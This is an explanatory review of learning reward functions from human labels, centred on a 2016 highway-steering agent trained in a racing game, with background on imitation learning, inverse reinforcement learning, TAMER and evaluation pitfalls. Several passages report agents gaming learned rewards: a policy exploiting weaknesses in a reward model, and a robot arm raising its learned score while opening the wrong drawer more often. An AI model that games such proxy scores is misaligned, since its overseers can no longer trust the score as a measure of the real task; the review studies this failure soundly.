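# Learning a reward function from a human instructor's judgements, and using it to train robots and vehicles

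## What does it mean to learn a reward from an instructor's judgements?

Learning a reward from human judgements is a way of training robots, vehicles and simulated agents to do tasks that are hard to define in code. A person watches an agent act and judges what it does, a model learns to predict those judgements, and the agent then practises with the model's predictions as its score. Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016), in *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator using Strong and Weak Human Supervision*, applied the idea to highway steering in a racing game. The agent first copies the steering of a human driver. An instructor then marks the agent's driving as good or bad, and a neural network learns to predict those marks from the screen image, a step Hilleli and El-Yaniv call reward induction. Finally, the agent keeps driving without the instructor and adjusts its steering to get the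 highest score it can from the network.

### States, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning is trial-and-error learning from a numerical score. At each step the agent observes a state (for the steering agent, the recent picture on the screen), takes an action (steer left, steer right, do nothing) and receives a reward, which is a single number. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. Rewards add up over time, and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later ones count for less: a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its face value. The total is the return,

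r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

and reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

Suppose a car approaches a bend. If it holds its course, it earns +1 now, while still in its lane, and −1 at each of the next three steps. If it turns early, it earns −1 now for clipping the line, then +1 at each of the next three steps. With γ = 0.9, holding course returns 1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 = −1.439 and turning early returns +1.439, so the agent learns to turn. With γ = 0.1, the same rewards give returns of +0.889 and −0.889, so the agent learns to hold its course and runs off the bend. A state's value is the expected return from that state. An action value, or Q-value, is the expected return after taking a particular action in a state. Many algorithms estimate Q-values and then take the action with the highest one.

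All this requires a reward. A video game already has one in its points, but for a physical task somebody has to write the reward, and people are bad at that. The Stanford lecture notes *Imitation Learning* give the example of an agent that earns a reward for each piece of trash it collects, and may learn to throw the trash back on the ground and pick it up again. Experts have trouble writing rewards too. *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) points out that researchers had devised many formulas for the stability of a robot's grasp, but the resulting grasps were worse than those people taught the robot by moving its arm by hand.

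### Copying a demonstrator

Imitation learning does not use a reward. A person performs the task while a computer records pairs of states and actions, and supervised learning (the technique that trains an image classifier on labelled photographs) fits a policy that predicts the person's action from the state. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, can work well. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a cloned policy that flew a quadrotor down a forest trail and another that drove a car in traffic on local roads.

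An imitation policy has seen only the states that a competent person gets into. If it turns late once, the car is closer to the verge than the driver ever was, and the policy has less data to go on there, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a policy that errs with probability ε on the demonstrator's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps once it is in control. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a run of 100 steps, that is ten mistakes, compared with a tenth of a mistake if errors did not lead to more errors. The paper's remedy, DAgger, lets the policy drive, asks the expert for the right action in every state the policy reached, adds the answers to the data and retrains the policy. Mistakes then grow roughly in proportion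 to T, provided the expert could recover from the policy's mistakes within a few steps.

That analysis suits choices from a short list, such as pressing a left or a right key. A real steering wheel turns through a continuous range of angles, which makes the worst case much worse. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert is also smooth and deterministic and the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. No algorithm that learns such an imitator from the expert's data alone can avoid this worst case. Other forms of policy can help, such as one that commits to several actions at a time (action chunking) or one that generates actions by removing noise (a diffusion policy). So can demonstrations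 that vary widely enough around the expert's usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both kinds of remedy. Since robot builders already use such policies, compounding error is a weaker reason to want a learned reward than it was in 2016.

However, supervised copying trains the agent to do what the person did, so the quality of the demonstrations limits the quality of the agent, as Hilleli and El-Yaniv note. A driver who handles the same bend differently on different laps adds noise. People also do not always approve of their own demonstrations. *Imitation Learning* cites an experiment in which people demonstrated good driving in a simulator and afterwards thought they had driven too aggressively, and a policy cloned from their driving would have copied that aggression.

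### What a person can supply

A demonstration requires the most of the person, who must be able to do the task using whatever controls the robot has.

To give evaluative labels, an instructor only watches and rates. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, accept any signal that can be converted to a number, such as a button press or a spoken "yes" or "no". However, the instructor has to apply the same standard from the first clip to the last, and Daniel and colleagues warn that people's ratings are considerably noisy.

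A person can pick the better of two rollouts (recorded runs of a policy), or of short pieces of them, without an absolute standard. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, contractors compared clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds per pair on average. A comparison can convey less information than a score, because, as Daniel and colleagues observe, a choice between two options carries one bit, while people's capacity to distinguish stimuli that vary in one respect is between 1.6 and 3.9 bits in psychological experiments. Christiano and colleagues nonetheless found comparisons easier to give in some domains and equally useful for learning what people want.

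In a takeover, the person supervises the agent and seizes control when something looks wrong. The person must pay constant attention and have a demonstrator's skill, but must use that skill at short notice and from a situation a demonstrator might never have got into. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes manual intervention as proactive feedback, which the person gives without being asked. It also notes that when people could object and don't, a learning system may interpret this as agreement, so not taking over can also convey a judgement.

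Each input constrains a reward model differently. In Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, a rating is a number to match: the model's predicted rewards, summed over the segment, should come out at the rating. A comparison fixes only an order. The usual assumption, which Christiano and colleagues also make, is that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

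e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the summed predicted rewards of the two clips. Equal sums mean a coin toss, a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Metz and colleagues turn demonstrations into comparisons too, by treating each as better than random behaviour, and they treat a corrected segment as better than the original. They tested six kinds of feedback, all generated by computer, and no single kind came out best in every environment.

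### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated in 2000, is an older way to get a reward from a person and is easy to confuse with reward induction. It starts from demonstrations and looks for a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour would be the best available. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) uses driving to explain the appeal. A programmer would otherwise have to list everything a driver cares about and decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign, whereas driving data already contain this information in some form.

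The classic method describes each state by a few features, such as speed or distance from the kerb, and takes the reward to be a weighted sum of them. It starts with a guess at the weights, runs reinforcement learning to find the best policy for that guess, compares the result with the demonstrations, and adjusts the weights so that the demonstrator scores higher than every policy found so far. This loop takes a lot of computation because each round contains a whole reinforcement learning problem. The demonstrations also aren't enough to identify the reward, since many rewards make the same behaviour optimal, and a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal. Practitioners therefore need an extra rule to choose among the candidates, for instance that the demonstrator should outscore the other policies by as wide a margin as possible.

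Fitting a reward to judgements is simpler than inverse reinforcement learning. The instructor labels particular states +1 or −1, and the network is trained to predict those labels. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies every condition of inverse reinforcement learning, but here it would be off by 1 on every label. The method doesn't assume that the person drove optimally, and fitting the reward requires no reinforcement learning. The data also include labelled failures, which a set of good demonstrations lacks.

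An advantage of inverse reinforcement learning is that the person never has to watch the agent. Like learning from judgements, it can produce an agent better than its teacher, if it recovers what the teacher was trying to do. Judgements also leave some ambiguity about the reward. If the model adds the same amount to the reward of every step, its predictions about clips of equal length don't change. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale their learned rewards to an average of zero before training on them.

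### Judging and doing

Judgements are useful because an instructor can tell a good attempt from a bad one even when they cannot perform the task well or demonstrate it. Zhang and colleagues compare the instructor to a sports coach, who usually cannot perform at the athlete's level but still gives useful feedback. Some tasks cannot be demonstrated at all. Knox and Stone mention robots with more motors than a simple interface can control, and Daniel and colleagues mention teaching a robot to throw a basketball.

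Hilleli and El-Yaniv conclude that their method could in principle create agents that do what the instructor cannot. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the agent learned to keep to a single lane, which the demonstrations had not shown but any driver can do. Christiano and colleagues come closer to the stronger claim with a simulated robot that learned a backflip from about an hour of comparisons. Controlling the joints of such a body by hand would be close to impossible, and the researchers did not see how to write a reward for the backflip either. Even so, the agent can improve only in ways the judge can notice. Knox and Stone expect an agent's performance to depend on the information its trainer provides.

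When a person judges the agent's own rollouts, the labels cover the situations the agent actually gets into, including ones that no demonstrator encounters, such as driving on the verge of a road. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) counts this as a main advantage of keeping a teacher in the loop, since cloned policies drift when the situations they meet differ from their training data, and the teacher's labels reduce that mismatch.

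The agent's behaviour changes as it learns. Daniel and colleagues argue that labels from the initial policy alone cannot be enough, because that policy rarely does anything well and the reward model would get almost no good examples. Later in training, the policy can find behaviour that no label covers, where the model's score is unreliable. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons while the policy trained, and report that this stopped it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Hilleli and El-Yaniv start from a policy that can already drive, which eases the shortage of good examples, and they allow for alternating repeated rounds of labelling and reinforcement learning.

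### From TAMER to vision-language models

Knox and Stone presented the first of these systems, *TAMER*, in August 2008 and described it more fully in 2009. It uses supervised learning to model a trainer's approval, and the agent picks the action that the model predicts the trainer will approve of most. In *Active Reward Learning* (July 2014), a real robot learned to grasp, requesting a rating only when its reward model was uncertain. Hilleli and El-Yaniv learned the reward directly from raw images in 2016. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues scaled the approach up to Atari games and simulated robots, with human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. These systems all trained a new reward model for each task or family of similar tasks. Recent work aims to use one model for many tasks, built on vision-language models, which are large networks trained on images or video together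 with text. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) estimates a robot's progress from an instruction and a picture of the goal. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole video of a robot's attempt from 1 to 5. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) was trained on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and estimates progress at every frame. The instructor is less directly involved in this recent work. Liang and colleagues produce comparisons without new human judgements, for example by running part of a successful video backwards and labelling the result as worse.

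## How did a driving agent learn from one hour of labels?

The highway-steering agent learned to drive in Assetto Corsa, a commercial racing game with unusually realistic physics. Hilleli and El-Yaniv presented the system at AAAI, a large AI conference, in *Toward Deep Reinforcement Learning without a Simulator* (2018). They used a purchased copy of the game, which gave them no access to the car's position or its angle to the road, so the agent had to learn from the picture on the screen. They also couldn't run the game faster than real time. Both restrictions apply to training a real car too. They estimate that an agent playing Atari games in an open emulator can train 100 times faster than theirs, which would cut their four days of reinforcement learning to about an hour.

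The task was much simpler than driving on a real highway. The agent had to stay in the second lane from the right on a four-lane road with no other vehicles, so it learned nothing about responding to other drivers. A hand-written controller read the speed off the screen and held it at 50 km/h, so the agent learned only to steer, by pressing the left key, the right key, or neither.

### Two hours of demonstrations

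A human demonstrator drove for about two hours on three of the game's tracks while a program saved the screen image and the pressed key every tenth of a second. This produced roughly 70,000 image-key pairs. The demonstrator drove as fast as possible without crashing and ignored the lane markings on the one track that had them.

The policy network learned to predict the key from two colour images of 192 by 144 pixels, taken half a second apart to give it some information about how the car is moving. Hilleli and El-Yaniv blanked out the speedometer so that no network could use it. The images pass through four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, so a filter that responds to the edge of the road does so wherever the edge appears. According to Hilleli and El-Yaniv's preprint, the layers have 6, 8, 16 and 16 filters of 4 by 4 pixels, and each layer is followed by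 a step that halves the width and height of the result. A layer of 100 units then combines the filters' outputs, and a last layer has one output for each action.

This is a small network, even for 2016. Its four convolutional layers together have about 7,500 adjustable parameters. The whole network has between 94,000 and 181,000, depending on how the layers handle the borders of the image.

A softmax function turns the three outputs into probabilities, and the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the key the person pressed. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9 and 4.6 if it was 0.01, so it penalizes confident mistakes the most.

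Hilleli and El-Yaniv wanted the imitation policy to drive just well enough to move around the track without wrecking the car, so that an instructor would have something to judge. They also used its parameters to initialize the reward network and the network that they later trained with reinforcement learning.

### One hour of labels

For the lane task, the instructor labelled about 30,000 new frames, a little under an hour of driving at ten frames a second. Each frame got +1 if the car was in the designated lane and −1 otherwise. Hilleli and El-Yaniv considered a graded reward, with very low values for dangerous situations, but found binary labels easier to give in real time.

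The instructor labelled thirty thousand frames but made far fewer separate decisions, because the correct label changes only when the car enters or leaves the lane.

The reward network has the same layers as the policy network, except that the last layer has one output instead of three. A tanh function keeps that output between −1 and 1. The loss is the squared difference between the output and the label. For a frame labelled +1, an output of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.04, and an output of −0.8 gives a loss of 3.24. Squared error pulls the output towards the average label for similar frames, so an output near zero means that the network can't predict which label applies.

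In the AAAI version, Hilleli and El-Yaniv say that the agent was driving while the instructor gave the labels. The preprint describes this arrangement as part of the general scheme, but for the lane experiment it mentions only "data recorded from a human instructor". The preprint also covers a second reward model, which rewarded the car for being on the road and facing the right way, and for which the good examples were all frames from the human demonstrations.

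What the labels cover depends on who drove. A person can deliberately visit all four lanes and both verges. An imitation policy follows the driving patterns it learned, so some lanes may have almost no examples, but the labels then cover the agent's own mistakes.

### How good is 97% accuracy?

Hilleli and El-Yaniv trained the reward network on 80% of the labelled frames and held back 20% for validation. The network classified 97% of the validation frames correctly. This figure is slightly inflated because they also used the validation frames to decide when to stop training, choosing the point where accuracy on them was highest.

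They do not report how they split the frames between training and validation, which is a bigger uncertainty. At 50 km/h the car moves 1.4 metres between one frame and the next, so neighbouring frames look almost the same. Each input also pairs the current frame with an earlier one, so two inputs recorded half a second apart share a frame. If the split was random, about 96% of the validation frames had an immediate neighbour in the training set, and the network could have scored well by matching each frame to a near-copy in its training data.

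Researchers have since measured how much this kind of leakage can inflate a score. In *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024) worked with Volvo on a network that finds objects in road images. They trained it on five driving sequences and tested it on two others, then copied more and more of the test images into the training data. The network's F1 score, which combines the share of objects it finds with the share of its detections that are right, rose from 0.49 with no copies to 0.57 with a tenth of the test images copied and 0.79 with all of them. Exact copies are a more extreme case than neighbouring frames, but near-copies are common too. In *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026) found many of them across random splits of drone video, and removed 98.5% of the overlap by keeping similar images on the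 same side of the split.

Holding back the end of each recording wouldn't have completely solved the problem. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compares three ways of splitting video for a network that separates the colour of surfaces from the light falling on them. Accuracy was 17.65 decibels (higher is better) with a random split, 17.28 with test frames from later in the same scenes, and 16.16 with entirely new scenes. Most of the inflation remained with the later frames because the objects and lighting stayed the same.

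Leakage is less of a problem for the steering agent than these numbers suggest. The lane labels and the reinforcement learning both came from a track called Black Cat County, so the reward network never had to recognise a lane on an unfamiliar road. It could rely on recalling near-copies of its training data as long as the agent kept encountering them. This stops working when the agent's driving changes and the car reaches positions or angles that the labelled hour did not include, and a random validation split can't measure accuracy there. The preprint includes a harder test of transfer, in which the reward model for staying on the road trained an agent on Mugello, a track that supplied no training data. The agent's reward rose there too, but that same reward model provided the only score for its driving.

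Accuracy also depends on how many frames carried each label, and Hilleli and El-Yaniv do not report that either. One of their results gives a clue. The imitation policy earned an average reward of −0.45 from the lane reward network. If nearly all the outputs are close to +1 or −1, and p is the share of time in the lane, then

p − (1 − p) = −0.45

and p is about 27%, close to the quarter that a driver with no preference among four lanes would manage. If the labelled frames had the same mix, a "network" that answered −1 to everything would be right 73% of the time. Against that baseline, 97% is still good, as it removes about nine-tenths of the errors.

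### From keys to action values

Hilleli and El-Yaniv trained the final agent with Q-learning. A Q-network estimates a Q-value for each action from the screen images, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. In one decision out of twenty, it picks an action at random instead, so that it keeps trying alternatives.

The discount factor was 0.9. The agent makes about ten decisions a second, so a reward one second away counts 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, as much as an immediate one, and a reward three seconds away counts 4% as much. The agent in effect plans for the next second or two, in which the car travels 14 to 28 metres. That is enough for lane keeping, where a steering mistake has consequences almost at once, but it would be too short for a manoeuvre such as overtaking.

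After each step, training moves the estimate for the chosen action towards a target, which is the reward just received plus 0.9 times the value of the best action in the next state. Suppose the reward network outputs 0.9 and the best next action has a value of 6. The target is then 0.9 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.3. If the Q-network's current estimate is 5.8, the loss is 0.5² = 0.25, and training raises the estimate a little.

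Taking the best next action creates a bias, because the values are all estimates and the highest is often an overestimate. These inflated values feed into the targets and spread. *Double* deep Q-learning reduces the bias by using two copies of the network. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), the current network picks the next action and an older copy supplies its value. An action whose value the current network overestimates is then less likely to inflate the target.

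The system drew its training examples from the 5,000 most recent frames, a little over eight minutes of driving. Capturing the image, computing the reward, choosing the action and updating the network took 70 milliseconds on average according to the AAAI version, or 7 according to the preprint. The previous key stayed pressed during that time, so with a 70-millisecond delay the car travelled about a metre before a new decision took effect.

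#### Why the last two layers come first

The Q-network has the same layers as the policy network, without the softmax. Hilleli and El-Yaniv copied the policy network's parameters into it, except those of the final layer, which they set at random. The copied layers already turned pictures of the road into features useful for steering. The outputs, however, had to change from encoding which key a person would press to giving sums of discounted reward, which can lie anywhere between −10 and 10 with this reward and discount.

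Hilleli and El-Yaniv therefore added a step before reinforcement learning. The imitation policy drove the car while training adjusted only the last two layers of the Q-network, until they could estimate how much lane reward that policy's driving would bring. Without this step, the random final layer would produce large errors at the start, and training on those errors could spoil the features in the earlier, convolutional layers. Once the last two layers gave sensible values, the Q-network took over the driving and all its layers began to learn. In the preprint, they also describe an alternative in which the Q-network drives from the beginning but only its last two layers learn for about the first 12 hours.

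Robot researchers still use versions of this step, now usually called critic warm-up. (A critic is a network that estimates values for a separate policy.) In *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), for example, the policy stays frozen while the critic trains for 10,000 steps on data that the starting policy collected.

Recent experiments suggest that the benefit may not last. Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, trained simulated robot arms on six tasks, starting from the same pretrained policy and varying only whether the Q-network had prior training on recorded data. Prior training helped little and sometimes hurt, and any early lead disappeared. They attribute this to the Q-network having learned the values of the starting policy, which differ from those of the policy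 that reinforcement learning eventually finds. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) reports a similar result for a critic pretrained on 64 tasks. On unfamiliar scenes and objects, it started well ahead of a critic trained from scratch, lost the lead within one round of training and then fell behind.

Unlike these robots, the steering agent has no separate policy. It drives by comparing its own Q-values, so it steers at random if those values are meaningless. It therefore needed some initial fitting more than a robot arm that already has a competent policy does. Even so, the accident counts show the same early gain that fades.

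### The safety network

Reinforcement learning involves trying actions that may go badly, and a crash also wastes time because the car gets stuck and the game has to restart. Hilleli and El-Yaniv added a safety network to take the agent out of dangerous situations. It has the same design as the reward network and outputs a number from −1 (most dangerous) to 1 (safest).

Its training data came from a separate session in which a person deliberately alternated between normal driving and driving on or beyond the edge of the road. Ordinary demonstrations would have contained too few examples of danger. Frames with the car on the road and facing the right way got the label +1, regardless of lane, and all others got −1.

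During reinforcement learning, the safety network scores every state. The Q-network steers while the score is above a preset threshold. If the score drops below it, the imitation policy takes over until the score recovers.

The imitation policy is an odd choice to rescue the car. It learned from a demonstrator who tried to avoid accidents, so it had little training at the verge, where it has to take control. Hilleli and El-Yaniv call the choice specific to their application. For a physical vehicle, they suggest a fixed sequence of actions that stops the car and hands control to a person or to an automatic system that returns the car to a safe position. In the game, the imitation policy still cut accidents sharply.

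### Counting accidents

A sudden drop in speed between two consecutive readings counted as an accident. The readings come from the speed display, so the accident count does not depend on the reward network. Hilleli and El-Yaniv report the average number of accidents per epoch for three training runs. An epoch is 15,000 frames, or 25 minutes. The totals in the last column are these averages multiplied by the number of epochs in each period (3, 9, 27 and 81).

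| Training run | Epochs 0–3 | Epochs 3–12 | Epochs 12–39 | Epochs 39–120 | Total accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 116.6 | 104.7 | 68.5 | 41 | about 6,460 |
| Imitation start | 67 | 65.3 | 68.1 | 44.5 | about 6,230 |
| Imitation start with safety module | 47 | 46.1 | 36.1 | 23.3 | about 3,420 |

The agent that started with random parameters initially crashed about every 13 seconds. Starting from the imitation policy instead prevented about 500 accidents in the first 12 epochs, a 39% reduction. The two agents had about the same number of accidents over the next 27 epochs, but over the last 81, the agent that started from imitation had about 280 more. Over all of training, starting from imitation reduced accidents by less than 4%. That difference could be due to chance, since the table gives no measure of variation across repeated runs.

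The safety module made a much bigger difference, reducing the total by 45% compared with the imitation start alone, and it helped in every period. The imitation policy had to take over in a smaller share of decisions as training went on, so the agent was getting into less trouble by itself. Hilleli and El-Yaniv also tried the module on an agent with random starting parameters, and that agent earned more reward than the same agent without the module. One likely reason is that an agent that stays on the road spends more of its limited time practising there.

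In the final epochs, both agents that had started from the imitation policy could complete tracks without accidents, which the average for the last period does not show. The table's 120 epochs of training come to 1.8 million frames, or about two days, but Hilleli and El-Yaniv report a total of 3.5 million frames and four days. In another experiment they define an epoch as 30,000 frames, which would fit the longer figure. If the table uses that definition too, the totals stand but the hourly accident rate is halved.

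The table shows which training method causes the fewest crashes, but it has no row for the imitation policy driving alone, so we can't tell from it whether the trained agent crashes less than the policy it started from.

Even the best run included more than 3,000 accidents, which no one would accept with a physical car. In the preprint, Hilleli and El-Yaniv described their implementation as scalable "even to real-world driving". In the AAAI version, they claim only that it extends to other driving games with keyboard steering, and they call training real robots this way a major open question.

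### A fifth of the labels

To test how much reward quality matters, Hilleli and El-Yaniv trained a second lane reward network on 20% of the labelled data, about 6,000 frames or ten minutes of driving, and it reached 66% validation accuracy. They then trained an agent on this weaker reward and scored its driving with the full reward network. This agent scored worse than the one trained on the full reward, and they concluded that the reward has to generalise well to states the instructor never labelled.

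An accuracy of 66% may be no better than guessing. If the labels had the same mix as the imitation policy's driving, always answering −1 would have scored 73%. So the experiment may have compared a good reward with one that carried almost no information about the lane, in which case we would expect a worse agent. The experiment also tested only two amounts of data, so it can't show how much labelling between ten minutes and an hour is enough. Reusing the policy network's features in the reward network should reduce the amount of labelling needed, but no run tested by how much.

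If Hilleli and El-Yaniv had kept a random fifth of the frames, almost every validation frame would still have had a close neighbour in the training set, and a network that relied on near-copies should have lost only a little accuracy. The fall from 97% to 66% is easier to explain if they kept one continuous stretch of driving, or if the network relied less on near-copies than a sceptic would suspect.

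The comparison also favored the agent trained with the full reward network, because that same network graded both agents. The gap between the agents is probably real, given how much the two reward networks differed in accuracy, but its size is hard to interpret.

### Grading the agent with its own reward

The same problem affects the main result. Hilleli and El-Yaniv measured driving quality mainly by the agent's average reward, which came from the same network that had trained it. If that network wrongly gave +1 to some stretch of the verge, an agent that learned to drive there would collect a high reward and be rated an excellent driver.

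In the preprint, Hilleli and El-Yaniv write that the average reward is "a sound performance measure" if the learned reward reliably reflects good driving. The 97% validation accuracy supports that assumption for driving that resembles the labelled hour. It is weaker evidence for the trained agent's own driving, because the agent could have found the network's errors during days of training, and nobody reports having labelled a sample of its frames afterwards. The accident count is independent of the reward network, but it doesn't measure lane choice, since an agent can avoid accidents in any lane.

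In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using the output of Robometer, the general-purpose robot reward model, as the reward. They then used the simulator's internal state, which Robometer does not receive, to check which drawer had opened. Successes rose by 10.2 percentage points, but cases in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. Robometer's average score also rose, so anyone looking only at the score would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures. When they instead rewarded the robot using the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

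This shows that a learned reward can rise while a failure gets worse, though not that the steering agent had a hidden fault of this kind. A lane is easier to recognise than the right drawer, and a network trained for a single track has less to get wrong than a model meant for every robot. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of automated ways to judge robot behaviour, concludes that a model's agreement with reference judgements and the improvement in the policies it trains diverge most when the model serves as a training reward. Researchers rarely report both measures for the same model.

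Hilleli and El-Yaniv also report that the trained agent outperformed the human's initial demonstration, meaning that it earned more lane reward than the imitation policy's −0.45. In the AAAI version they add that the comparison is not exactly "apples to apples", since the agent had trained to stay in one lane and the imitation policy had not. The demonstrator had been racing and ignoring the lanes, so a low lane score was expected and doesn't indicate poor driving. A fairer comparison would have been with a second imitation policy, trained on an hour of a person keeping to the designated lane. That would have taken about as much human time as the labels did, and it would have shown whether an agent learns more from an hour of a person's judgements than from an hour of their driving.

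The comparison shows that the labels changed the agent's behaviour, because nothing else in the system contained information about the designated lane. This conclusion holds unless the reward network's predictions for the new driving were badly wrong.

Researchers could now check this by calculating from the car's position how much of the time the agent spends in its lane, without relying on the network that trained it. *A Simulation Benchmark for Autonomous Racing with Large-Scale Human Data* (2024) provides an open interface to Assetto Corsa that reports the car's speed and its distance from the track edges and from a reference line, although the game still runs only in real time. Earlier projects that used the game, including Hilleli and El-Yaniv's, released neither interfaces nor code, so a new team would first have to rebuild the agent from the published description.

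## What does an instructor's label measure?

The highway agent's instructor marked each frame good or bad, and Q-learning then added up the predicted marks over the next second or two of driving. Adding them up makes sense if "good" describes only the frame being marked. But people who watch a learner also use "good" to mean that a move will turn out well, or that it is better than what the learner did last time, and each meaning calls for a different learning algorithm.

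### What squared error extracts from the labels

Suppose that an instructor labels a state s good (+1) with probability p and bad (−1) with probability 1 − p. If the reward model outputs r for that state, its expected squared error is

p(r − 1)² + (1 − p)(r + 1)²

The slope of this expression in r is 2(r + 1 − 2p), which is zero when r = 2p − 1. With enough labels and a flexible enough network, the learned reward is therefore

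R(s) = 2P(good | s) − 1

The reward measures how often the instructor approves of a state, not how strongly. A state that the instructor approves nine times out of ten gets 0.8, and a state that splits the labels evenly gets 0. If the instructor always rejects both a car slightly over the lane marking and a car about to hit the barrier, both get −1, and the agent has no reason to prefer the first.

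Now suppose the instructor presses the wrong key with probability e, whatever the state. The probability of a "good" label becomes p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, and the learned reward becomes

2[p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e] − 1 = (1 − 2e)(2p − 1)

which is the old reward times (1 − 2e). With 10% slips, every reward shrinks to 80% of its size. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy earns the most, so these slips do no lasting harm as long as e is below one half. They do cost labels. The differences between states shrink while individual labels stay about as scattered as before, so the number of labels needed to detect a difference grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)². That is 1.6 times as many at 10% slips and 25 times as many at 40%.

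Errors that depend on the state are more dangerous. Suppose two positions on the road deserve rewards of 0.8 and 0.4. Low sun hides the lane markings at the first position, and the instructor presses the wrong key there 30% of the time. The view is clear at the second. The errors multiply the first reward by 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, which reduces it to 0.32, below the second. The agent therefore learns to prefer the worse position, and more labels of the same kind only increase the model's confidence in the wrong order.

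### Three meanings of "good"

The meaning of a label matters even when the labels are perfect, as a small example shows. A robot moves between a far square and a near square, and from the near square it can enter a charging dock, which ends the episode. Docking gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. For each meaning, the table gives the number a flawless instructor would assign to each move, and the return from the near square if the agent adds those numbers up.

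| | Immediate reward | Value of the move | Advantage of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far square to near square | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Near square to dock | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Near square back to far square | 0 | 0.81 | −0.19 |
| Return from docking at once | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Return from shuttling forever | 0 | 8.5 | −1 |

The second column already includes future reward. Stepping back delays docking by two steps, so that move is worth 0.9², or 0.81. The third column subtracts the value of the robot's usual behaviour in that square, which we assume here is the best possible behaviour.

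An agent that adds up the numbers in the second column counts future rewards twice, so it shuttles back and forth forever, collecting 0.81 and 0.9 in turn. It behaves correctly if it instead takes the move with the highest number, since 1 is greater than 0.81. The first column fails when the agent looks only at the next number, because every move from the far square earns 0 and gives it no guidance.

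### Acting on the judgement directly

TAMER, the 2009 system that learns to predict a trainer's approval, treats labels as the second column does. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2015), Knox and Stone describe its three steps. It spreads each piece of feedback over the agent's recent actions, fits a function Ĥ(s, a) to the result by supervised learning, and takes the action with the highest Ĥ. This amounts to reinforcement learning with a discount factor of zero. Its update after feedback h is

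θ ← θ + α(h − Σ wⱼĤ(sⱼ, aⱼ)) Σ wⱼ∇Ĥ(sⱼ, aⱼ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, α is the step size, ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, and wⱼ is the share of the feedback that belongs to step j.

The approach is simple because the trainer does the planning, but Knox and Stone point out that this means the trainer has to micromanage. The model stores which moves the trainer likes, but not their purpose, so if something blocks the usual route to the goal, the agent can't work out another.

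Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced TAMER's linear model with a deep network and changed the update to

θ ← θ − η∇[w(Ĥ(s, a) − h)²]

for each recent step separately, where η is again a step size. Suppose a trainer gives +1 and two steps share it equally. The original update is satisfied if the model predicts 2 for one step and 0 for the other, because their weighted sum is 1. Deep TAMER's update pulls both predictions towards 1, which Warnell and colleagues think is closer to what trainers mean. Deep TAMER also stores all feedback and trains on it repeatedly, since a trainer gives a signal only about once every 25 steps.

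Earlier deep reinforcement learning agents had scored 35 to 70 points out of 270 in the Atari game Bowling after days of training. Using Deep TAMER, nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, giving around 1,000 signals. These agents' average score passed the trainers' average after seven minutes, and six of the nine people ended up with an agent that bowled better than they did. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images in 15 minutes. Bowling suits a greedy agent, though, because one throw involves few decisions and the trainer soon sees how many pins fall.

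### Judging against current behaviour

TAMER needs labels that stay the same as the agent improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people give such labels. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a green area. The dog made three runs. The first two differed between groups, but on the third the dog always took the same safe but roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the first step of the third run an average of +9.8 if the dog had cut through the green area on its earlier runs, −18.3 if it had taken the roundabout route, and −10.8 if it had taken the best route.

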